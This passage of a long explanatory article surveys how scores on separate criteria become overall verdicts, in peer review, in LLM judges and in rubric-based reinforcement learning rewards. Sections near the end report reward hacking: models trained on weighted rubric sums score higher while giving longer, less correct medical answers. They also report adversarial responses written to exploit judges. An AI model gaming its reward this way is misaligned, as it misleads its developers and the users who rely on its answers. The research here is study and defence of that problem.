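| Coverage of the required aspects | 0.83 | 21% |
| Constructiveness | 0.37 | 9% |
| Support for its claims | 0.31 | 8% |
| Understanding of the paper | 0.25 | 6% |

The average overall rating rose from 3.73 to 4.29, and all the increases were statistically significant. The average of the four criterion scores also rose, by 11% of its range, so using it in place of the overall rating wouldn't have solved the problem. A formula can make the combining step consistent without correcting a bias that the criterion scores already share.

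The experiment used only ten reviews, and the evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study. Their ratings had no consequences, and they might have been more careful if the ratings had affected someone's career. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the padded reviews went to more generous evaluators.

Goldberg and colleagues found a similar pattern when authors rated reviews of their own papers. They compared 418 pairs of reviews, each with one recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection. The two reviews in a pair were similar in length and had received similar ratings from other evaluators. Authors rated the favorable review 1.41 points higher overall, and about 1 to 1.3 points higher on each criterion. As with the racial gap at NIH, the disparity was present in the criterion scores too.

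The wider study collected 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. When two people evaluated the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better 28 to 32% of the time, depending on the criterion. Random scores would produce 50% disagreement. For papers at NIPS 2016, the equivalent rate was 25 to 30%.

To measure subjectivity, Goldberg and colleagues used Noothigattu and colleagues' method to fit a shared monotone mapping from criterion scores to overall ratings. The evaluators' overall ratings differed from the mapping's predictions by 0.45 points on average. For reviews of papers at the same conference, the average difference was 0.40 points after conversion to the same seven-point scale. The mapping did almost as well on evaluations that weren't used to fit it, so it wasn't merely fitting random variation. But, as at ICLR, the average difference overstates how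 much evaluators disagree about priorities.

These problems also affect experiments on peer review, because many evaluate a new policy by how highly editors or other reviewers rate the resulting reviews. If a conference tests a form with more criteria and reviewers respond by writing more, evaluators might rate those reviews higher even if the extra text helps nobody. A more reliable test would measure something that padding can't improve, such as how many planted errors the reviewers find.

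## How AI judges combine criteria

A language model that grades an answer or reviews a paper can score each criterion separately and have a fixed formula combine the scores (explicit aggregation), or it can read all the criteria and give one overall score (implicit aggregation). In most direct tests so far, explicit aggregation has made little difference or made grading worse, although formulas usually beat people's overall judgments in hiring and admissions.

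### How closely overall scores follow criterion scores

Kitch and Shah used their algorithm for learning mappings to compare human and AI reviews of the same ICLR 2024 papers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated the AI reviews. Each review gave scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall rating from 1 to 10.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | People |
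|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 27,857 | 27,834 | 27,857 |
| Squared error that no monotone mapping could remove | 0.32 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| The same, as a typical gap in points | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Squared distance from people's mapping | 0.97 | 5.16 | |
| The same, as a typical gap in points | 1.0 | 2.3 | |

GPT-4o's overall ratings were much easier to predict from its criterion scores than people's were, but Llama's were almost as hard to predict as people's. GPT-4o may have been more predictable partly because a single model wrote all its reviews, while the human reviews came from many people with different priorities. That doesn't explain Llama's result, since Llama was also a single model.

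GPT-4o's low error could partly reflect a narrow range of scores. A judge that gave every paper a 6 would have an error of zero on this measure. Kitch and Shah note that GPT-4o used only part of the scale for criterion scores. This also makes the distance between its mapping and people's less certain, because Kitch and Shah measured that distance on the criterion scores people gave. Where GPT-4o never gave those scores, the algorithm had to estimate the overall rating it would have given.

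Llama's large distance doesn't show that it weighted the criteria differently from people. If it had used the same weights but rated every paper 2.3 points higher, the squared distance would be about the same. Kitch and Shah call their analysis a case study that is not comprehensive enough to support conclusions. Both models date from 2024.

Another measure, schematic adherence, is the share of variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its own criterion scores explain. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) quotes an earlier study's results, which range from 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The top figure is close to the 74.8% for NIH panels. The paper treats the unexplained part as implicit bias, but random variation or a legitimate consideration missing from the rubric would also lower adherence.

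A close fit between criterion scores and the overall score can also come from the order in which a model writes them. Language models generate text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. A model that gives the criterion scores first can choose an overall score to match them, while one that gives the overall score first can choose criterion scores to justify it. Human reviewers can do the same, but with a model, researchers can prevent it by asking for each score in a separate call that leaves out the other scores.

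### Why consistent judges can still be wrong

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of AI responses in seven languages. For each pair, people chose the better response, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice. Twelve AI judges then made the same comparisons. The judges could write explanations that supported their verdicts even when they disagreed with people. Checking whether a judge's reasons match its verdict therefore doesn't show whether the verdict is right.

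Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer but write no text. All five graded the same 5,003 pairs of a submission and a criterion, taken from nine sets of essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other texts.

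On all seven sets that used graded scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. For one set of chatbot replies, average agreement was 0.66 between judges but 0.31 between judges and labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Always guessing the same level would have matched 60.0% of the labels in that set, more than any of the three language models matched. On the most confident errors made by Jev, one of the decision models, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 50.3%. More expensive models from the same companies also made those errors.

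Some of these errors may be differences in convention. Most of the judges gave lower scores than people did, which could happen if human graders were lenient by unwritten convention. But errors with a common cause don't average out, whatever that cause is. Suppose three judges each get 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of the time. If they all get the same questions wrong, the majority vote is still wrong 30% of the time. In the tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, no majority vote did better than the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

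Combining repeated calls to one model reduces the random variation in its ratings, which can be large. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared repeated ratings of the same responses by twelve judges. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating for that response.

Asking an AI judge for the same rating repeatedly won't correct a bias in how it uses numbers. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed the numbers on a rating scale but kept the meaning of each level clear. A judge that followed the descriptions would give equivalent ratings on both scales. Reversing the scale generally reduced agreement compared with repeating the original test, and every judge was affected to some degree. Larger models didn't necessarily do better. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was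 more affected than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

### One full rubric or several criteria

RAND, a research organization, compared several ways of turning a rubric into a grade. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used four benchmarks that experts had graded: 235 student essays (PERSUADE), 596 responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers to biology questions (BioTAQ) and attempts by AI agents to order DNA (TwistDNA). They tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic with these methods:

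- Single rubric: the model reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- List of items: the model checks each required item in a separate call, and the grade is the number of items present.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a formula combines their scores using fitted weights.
- Prompt optimization: software called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce grading errors on practice examples.

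The report's main result is that the single rubric cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The baselines, Prometheus 1 (an older model trained for grading) and GPT-4.1 nano (a small, cheap model), also used a single rubric, so the drop shows the benefit of a stronger model rather than a different method.

The full results do allow a comparison between methods. Each cell in the table gives a grader's average error as a percentage of the scale, first for the single rubric and then for the alternative.

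| Model | Essays: single, decomposed | Harmful requests: single, decomposed | Biology: single, list | DNA orders: single, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4, 13.6 | 9.8, 23.5 | 12.0, 14.4 | 3.8, 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9, 15.5 | 10.5, 19.6 | 13.1, 14.6 | 4.5, 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8, 14.2 | 11.4, 21.8 | 15.2, 13.6 | 4.1, 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9, 16.7 | 14.6, 25.1 | 17.5, 14.8 | 10.5, 13.1 |
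| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6, 18.0 | 13.3, 38.7 | 26.3, 15.5 | 6.0, 8.1 |

Decomposition did worse than the single rubric in all ten comparisons, though the difference for GPT-4.1 on essays was tiny. The list of items helped the three smaller models on biology questions, which had up to 22 items each. It didn't help the two larger models on those questions, or any model on DNA orders. There were only 48 biology questions, so most of the differences on that benchmark could be due to chance.

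Dev and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini divide each rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria. The rubric for essays had two criteria and the one for harmful requests had three, with three subcriteria under each criterion. An algorithm then chose the weights that gave the smallest error on 85 synthetic examples. GPT-4.1 had written each example to deserve a particular score, and the researchers kept it only if o4-mini independently gave it that score. A person reviewed the resulting criteria and weights and changed none.

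Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted the synthetic examples too closely. Their figures support this. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and the same tree structure, the error was 9.0% on synthetic essays but 14.2% on real ones. Some of that gap may arise because the filter removed borderline essays, which are harder to grade. They also had few examples for the number of weights. Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per predictor calls for 90 to 120 examples for six subcriteria and 135 to 180 for nine.

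The weighted sum may also have been the wrong way to combine the criterion scores. Under the essay rubric, a score of 3 or lower requires only "one or more" of several weaknesses, so a single serious weakness can keep the grade low. This resembles a minimum rule, whereas a weighted sum lets good grammar make up for a poor argument. The problem could be worse for harmful requests, where a polite, well-organized refusal should score zero but may earn partial credit on some subcriteria.

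In hiring, much of formulas' advantage over human experts came from applying the same weights to every candidate. Dev and colleagues' graders had less inconsistency to correct because they ran at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the random variation in a model's output. Dev and colleagues also measured success by agreement with experts' grades, so a formula could not outperform the experts, whereas the hiring studies compared both with later job performance.

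Decomposition changed the rubric's wording, its structure and the combining rule at once, so the study can't show which change made the results worse. Testing the same subcriteria with equal weights, and then with a single overall score from the model, would help separate the causes.

### The case for separate calls

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) instead recommend sending each criterion to the judge in a separate call and combining the answers with a formula, as their open-source software does. They argue that this reduces halo effects and confusion between criteria, lets developers measure how reliable each score is, and shows which requirements an answer failed.

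For criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't, the formula adds the weights of those it meets and divides by the total of the positive weights. Negative weights act as penalties, and the result can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3, completeness 2, clarity 1 and dangerous advice −2. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but gives dangerous advice scores (6 − 2) / 6 = 0.67. If the penalty were −6, any answer that gave dangerous advice would score 0, so a large enough penalty turns the weighted sum into a gate.

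Rao and Callison-Burch created 100 synthetic chatbot conversations to test the software on conflicting criteria. Some were factually wrong but naturally written. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On the four criteria with graded scales, it matched exactly only 38 to 58% of the time but came within one level 85 to 93% of the time. It identified 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. An overall score could hide that weakness, because Gemini still ranked the conversations in much the same order as the reference scores did (correlation 0.81).

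The choice of judge mattered more than the other settings tested. With the default settings, Gemini matched 60.4% of all reference labels, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. A language model also produced those labels, so these figures partly measure agreement between models. The main experiments don't compare separate calls with a single call for the whole rubric, so they don't test the central recommendation.

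### Whether AI judges confuse criteria

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of AI judges, warns that they often confuse distinct qualities such as fluency and relevance. As with NIH's criterion scores, though, an essay's scores may correlate because of its real quality rather than a halo effect.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines this using the halo that remains in each judge's scores after a statistical model has accounted for other influences. In the first analysis, four of the twelve AI judges showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. The researchers then collected new AI scores on the same traits that the human raters had used, and analyzed people and AI judges together:

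| | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of essays | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of essays | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the joint analysis, no AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone person on either set, though the typical AI judge still showed some. The human halo figures rose from 0.00–0.26 when the researchers analyzed people alone to 0.36–0.59 in the joint analysis, even though the people's scores were the same. Halo figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the analyses match.

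Weak judges may ignore a criterion. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) used essays from the Thai bar exam, where graders must consider both the final answer and the legal reasoning. One small model gave a high grade whenever the final answer was correct, however poor the reasoning. Another gave a low grade whenever the essay left out the decisive citation, even if the answer was correct. In effect, each model let one part of the two-part rubric decide the grade. More capable judges avoided this. Where the rubric allowed two legitimate readings, they converged on the one that most of the human examiners took.

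Ordinary benchmarks may contain too few conflicts between criteria to reveal such problems. In the data from Mikhailov and colleagues, people preferred different responses on different criteria in only 10.2% of comparisons. In the rest, a judge could copy its overall preference to every criterion without choosing the wrong response, although it would miss many ties.

### What separate calls change

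Mikhailov and colleagues also compared asking about each criterion in a separate call with asking about all of them together. They measured agreement with people using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights each possible answer equally, so a judge can't score well just by choosing the most common one. Separate calls lowered the average score by 0.2 points when judges gave only verdicts. The drop was 3.0 points when judges also had to explain their verdicts, and every judge did worse. Seeing the criteria side by side may help a judge tell them apart.

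In their later study of decision models, Rao and Callison-Burch had the language models score one criterion at a time and also score the whole rubric at once. Their main conclusions held in both cases, including the finding that judges repeat each other's errors. Separate calls prevent one score from influencing another, but they can't correct a misunderstanding that the model repeats in every call.

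Scoring responses on each criterion before giving a verdict may help weaker judges more than stronger ones. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges with seven sets of criteria. Each judge chose the better of two responses, either after only reading the criteria or after scoring both responses on each criterion. Averaged over the seven sets, scoring first raised agreement with people's preferences by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge, and by 0.2 points for DeepSeek-V3, but lowered it by 0.6 points for Kimi K2.5, the largest. The pattern resembles RAND's biology results, where checking items separately helped only the smaller models, but three judges are too few to establish a rule.

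How developers divide the task also matters. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges how well a reference text supported an answer. Judging each claim in the answer separately did worse than an overall judgment on two datasets where completeness mattered. Every claim in an answer can be correct even if the answer leaves out half of what it should include. On one of those datasets, checking whether the answer covered each part of the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than an overall judgment.

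Those results depend partly on how strictly the labels treat completeness. On 60 examples that Zhang labeled by hand with a looser standard, every judge did slightly better by splitting the answer than by judging it as a whole. Like splitting, a rubric can overlook omissions if all its criteria concern what the answer contains.

### Rubrics as measuring instruments

Roy and colleagues treat a rubric and a judge together as a measuring instrument, so changing the rubric changes the instrument even if the model stays the same. In their example, a store's policy gives customers 30 days to return electronics, but a chatbot promises 60. A judge told to look for answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" might still give the chatbot's answer a high score because it is fluent.

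They examined whether the criteria were well formed, whether different judges agreed when using them, how well the verdicts predicted people's preferences, and how easily a bad response could earn a high score. For the last test, one model wrote 500 responses per criterion, trying to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scored each response from 0 to 10, and a third model, which didn't see the score, decided whether the response was a genuine exploit. A response counted as a successful attack if it scored at least 7 and the third model confirmed the exploit.

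The researchers compared their own rubrics with those from five earlier methods. One of these, AgentEval, writes criteria from a description of the task, while two others, Inverse CAI and Auto-Rubric, derive them from examples of people's preferences.

| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% |
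| PReMISE, after repair | 0.52 | 36% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

No method did best on every test. Of these methods, Auto-Rubric produced the criteria that were hardest to exploit, but judges agreed least when using them. Judges agreed almost equally well when using criteria from AgentEval and Inverse CAI, but attacks succeeded much more often against Inverse CAI. The absolute attack success rates are uncertain because a majority of three human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits they checked.

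Roy and colleagues repaired a rubric by giving a model examples of the judge's mistakes and having it propose changes to the criteria. The model could propose upper limits on a score, as well as rules that stop strength in one respect from making up for weakness in another. NIH's limit on the overall score works similarly. Roy and colleagues accepted a change only if it reduced successful attacks without lowering agreement between judges on the examples used for development. On other examples, agreement fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519.

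The choice of criteria affected accuracy more than whether the judge scored them first. Some of the original criteria, such as length, distinguished between responses without showing which one people preferred. People preferred the longer response about half the time. Dropping such criteria and selecting better ones raised agreement with people's preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%. Scoring an irrelevant criterion carefully doesn't make it useful, although a formula could give it a weight of zero.

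### AI reviewers in use

The Stanford computer scientists Yixing Jiang and Andrew Ng built a free online reviewer that uses explicit aggregation. As Jiang and Ng, in *Tech Overview*, explain, the system searches for related papers, writes a review and scores the paper on seven dimensions:

- originality
- importance of the question
- support for the claims
- soundness of the experiments
- clarity
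- value to other researchers
- treatment of earlier work

Jiang and Ng used a linear regression to turn seven criterion scores into an overall score from 1 to 10. They fitted its weights to human scores for 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, then tested it on 147 others. By Dawes's rule, a regression with seven predictors needs 105 to 140 cases, so 150 papers were just enough to fit it.

The AI score correlated at 0.42 with one human reviewer's score, and two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.41 with each other. Jiang and Ng take this to mean the system is approaching human performance. But individual reviewers are noisy, so matching one is a modest standard. If human reviewers' errors are independent, one reviewer's score would correlate at √0.41 ≈ 0.64 with the average of a very large panel. The AI score would correlate at 0.42 / 0.64 ≈ 0.66 with that average, and the mean of two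 human reviewers would correlate at 0.76. The AI score therefore predicts the panel's opinion about as well as one person does. It would also share any bias common to the whole panel, because the regression was fitted to human scores.

The AI score predicted acceptance less well than one human score did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the AI score would rank the accepted paper higher 75% of the time, compared with 84% for the human score. Jiang and Ng point out that the human score has an unfair advantage because it helped determine the decision.

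The organizers of AAAI's 2026 conference used AI reviews on a much larger scale but left the verdict to people. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that each of 22,977 papers received one AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The system produced them all in less than a day for under $1 per paper.

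The review system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then combined the findings into a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Each stage received the results of the earlier ones, whereas Autorubric uses separate calls. This lets the system connect a weak experiment to an exaggerated claim, but an early mistake can influence every later stage.

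The organizers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about AI and human reviews from -2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine measures:

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not previously considered | +0.61 |
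| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |

On the other three, respondents thought AI reviews more likely to overemphasize minor issues (a difference of 0.38), contain technical errors (0.22) and give unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, some also said AI reviewers had trouble judging which problems mattered most. These are failures in weighing criteria. A reviewer can find every flaw in a paper and still reach a bad verdict by treating a missing reference as seriously as an invalid proof.

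The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from AI. Many found the AI reviews too long, and their length may have raised some ratings, as padding did in the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues. But Biswas and colleagues also ran a test whose results padding can't improve. They inserted errors into published papers, and their system caught substantially more of them than a language model with a simple prompt did.

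Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Nearly half (46.6%) thought it had found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% thought it had missed points that a person would probably have caught.

A later study, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested three AI review systems and a simple prompt with six language models. It checked whether their reviews favored the better of two papers, as judged by signals such as citations and acceptance decisions. The best combination, the OpenAIReview system running GPT-5.5, chose correctly 83.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Citations and acceptance are imperfect measures of quality, so a system could do well by predicting what is popular with researchers.

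Other systems use AI for the combining step as well. United Nations University's *From Months to Days* describes a system in which specialist agents each assess one aspect of a paper, and editor agents combine their assessments into weighted scores and a recommendation. When models disagree, further agents resolve the conflict. But if all the agents run on similar models, they may make the same errors, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

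AI reviewers may also be weakest on the criteria that matter most to people. *ReviewerToo* (2025) found them strong at checking facts and covering earlier literature, but weak at judging new methods and theoretical contributions. Of the criteria scored at ICLR in 2026, contribution best predicted human ratings. If a formula also gave contribution the most weight, an AI reviewer's least reliable judgment would count the most. Fitting the weights to the AI's own scores, as Jiang and Ng did, would reduce the influence of an unreliable score, but the verdict would then depend less on whether a paper contributes anything new.

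## Rubrics as a training signal

A bad mapping from criterion scores to verdicts does more damage in training than in grading. An AI judge's mistake in grading a finished answer affects only that answer's score, but if developers use the judge's scores to train a model, the model learns to write more answers of whatever kind scores well.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. For math and code, a program can often check the result and set the reward. For other tasks, developers have usually trained a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A rubric lets developers directly control how much each quality counts. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that people's choices don't allow this, because each choice is a single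 label.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this loop:

1. The training program picks a prompt, such as a medical question, and the rubric for it.
2. The model writes 16 answers.
3. An AI judge grades each answer against the rubric.
4. A formula, or the judge itself, combines the grades into one number, the reward.
5. The program compares each reward with the average for that prompt.
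6. It adjusts the model so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The last two steps use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers get 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the results are -1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. A judge that is equally strict with every answer therefore does no harm, but a mapping that ranks the answers wrongly trains the model in the wrong direction. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

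### How HealthBench adds up points

Much of the research on rubric rewards measures success with HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote specific criteria for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between -10 and 10 points. One criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

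An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. As in Autorubric, the score is the total points for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the highest possible total, but a HealthBench conversation can score below 0. Suppose a rubric gives 7 and 5 points for two pieces of good advice and deducts 8 for dangerous advice. An answer with only the 7-point advice and the dangerous advice scores (7 − 8) / 12 ≈ −0.08.

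*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes an average across conversations that gives each conversation equal weight, however many criteria it has. A point therefore counts for more in a conversation with a shorter rubric.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) checked the judge, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. Its agreement with physicians was 0.707 on a scale where 1 is perfect (macro-F1), compared with 0.681 between physicians. Matching physicians is a modest standard, since they often disagreed with each other. The check also covered only whether an answer meets a criterion, not whether the criterion deserves 7 points or 3.

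Agnoli and colleagues then graded Google's AI-written search summaries, which earned 38.2% of the available points. Some rubrics named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid. The total score doesn't show how often summaries made such claims, but 22.2% of those graded with these rubrics did.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. Other language models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. With explicit aggregation, the reward was the weighted share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged the answer to meet. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. With implicit aggregation, the same judge gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

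Implicit aggregation did best overall. Its relative gains over training on a judge's ratings without a rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weighted sums easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

One of their rubrics suggests why. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood during the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion would still get 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. Yet the instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one an answer must meet to be valid, and a weighted sum cannot enforce that requirement. A judge giving one overall rating can treat the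 wrong dose as decisive, though the study doesn't test how often it did.

In another experiment, they trained models on some HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
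| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

All three rubrics used implicit aggregation. In a separate comparison, removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important changed the score only from 37.2% to 38.8%. As in Dawes's studies of human judgment, the choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. But HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, so a model could score higher on it without giving better advice.

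### Sum, gate and minimum

Suppose a rubric gives correctness a weight of 0.5, and tone and completeness 0.25 each. Answer A scores 0.2 for correctness and 1 for both tone and completeness. Answer B scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.3 for both tone and completeness.

| Mapping | Answer A | Answer B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.60 | 0.40 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.55 | A |
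| Weighted sum, but 0 if correctness is below 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | B |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.3 | B |

Training on the weighted sum makes polite, thorough and mostly wrong answers more likely. An answer that scored 1 on every criterion would still earn the highest reward, but the model can only learn from answers it writes. If it can easily improve its tone but rarely gets the facts right, most of its early reward will come from better tone.

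A gate on correctness prevents this, but it also lets a single grading error decide the outcome. If the judge gives an answer 0.45 for correctness when it deserves 0.55, the weighted sum falls by only 0.05, but the gate cuts the reward to zero. The problem grows when a gate requires several criteria at once. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of met criteria as unmet, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all ten criteria will pass only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A weighted sum would lose about 5% on average.

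Second, the reward doesn't distinguish between answers below the floor. If every answer to a prompt scores between 0.1 and 0.4 for correctness, they all get zero, and GRPO has nothing to learn from. The minimum rule would still give the most correct one the highest reward, as long as correctness was every answer's lowest score. Developers could also keep a small reward below the floor. In this example, an answer that passes always gets at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If failed answers got 0.4 times their correctness score, their reward would be less than 0.2, so they would rank below every answer that passed, but more correct answers would still get more.

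*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a floor to grade Chinese medical answers, though not to train models. Each case has 30 criteria. An answer that meets fewer than 10 gets nothing, one that meets 10 gets 1/21 of full credit, and each further criterion adds another 1/21. Across 11 leading models, average scores ranged from 39.6% to 52.1% when measured as the share of criteria met, and from 17.8% to 32.9% with the floor. Zheng and colleagues chose the floor because physicians' answers met 10.19 criteria on average. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero. The floor also counts all criteria equally, so an answer can pass while missing the most important one.

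### Higher scores, worse answers

Training can raise a rubric score without improving the answers, either because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by training models with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), then checking the results with a panel of three leading models.

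At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which an answer had just begun to earn credit. With the weak judge, the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. The most common, at 32.9% of cases, was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A gate that combines several checks in one question makes this mistake more likely.

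A stronger judge didn't solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. After the model's medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding a fault.

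The evidence of decline comes from AI judges, not from doctors or patients. But Wolfe notes that AI judges tend to favor longer answers, which makes their preference for the original model's shorter answers harder to dismiss.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern by grading a model every 20 training steps on difficult HealthBench questions. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. If the stronger judge were always too strict, its scores would be lower throughout, but that alone wouldn't make them fall while the other judge's rose. In science, the stronger judge's score dropped by 21.5 points from its peak.

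### Changing only the mapping

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the most direct test of the mapping's role. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care. The researchers used none of these criteria in training.

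| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the training reward was a weighted sum of criterion scores, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half. The trained model's answers were four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

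The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training began. They edited the untrained model's answers and graded them again. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Even a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by about 1 point.

The grouped rewards are sums in which each group of criteria acts as a gate. A group covers one stage of care, such as ruling out emergencies, and adds its weight to the reward only if the answer meets every criterion in it. An easy criterion therefore raises the reward only when the answer also meets the hard ones in its group. Suppose a group consists of the decision about urgent care and a reminder to drink fluids. If the model gets the decision right 20% of the time, it can receive the group's weight at most 20% of the time, even if it always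 adds the reminder. In the rewritten version, each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and asking for one overall score recovered 38%. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. Putting every criterion into one large gate gave similar appropriateness but lower coverage. With this gate, about two-thirds of the groups of sampled answers got identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

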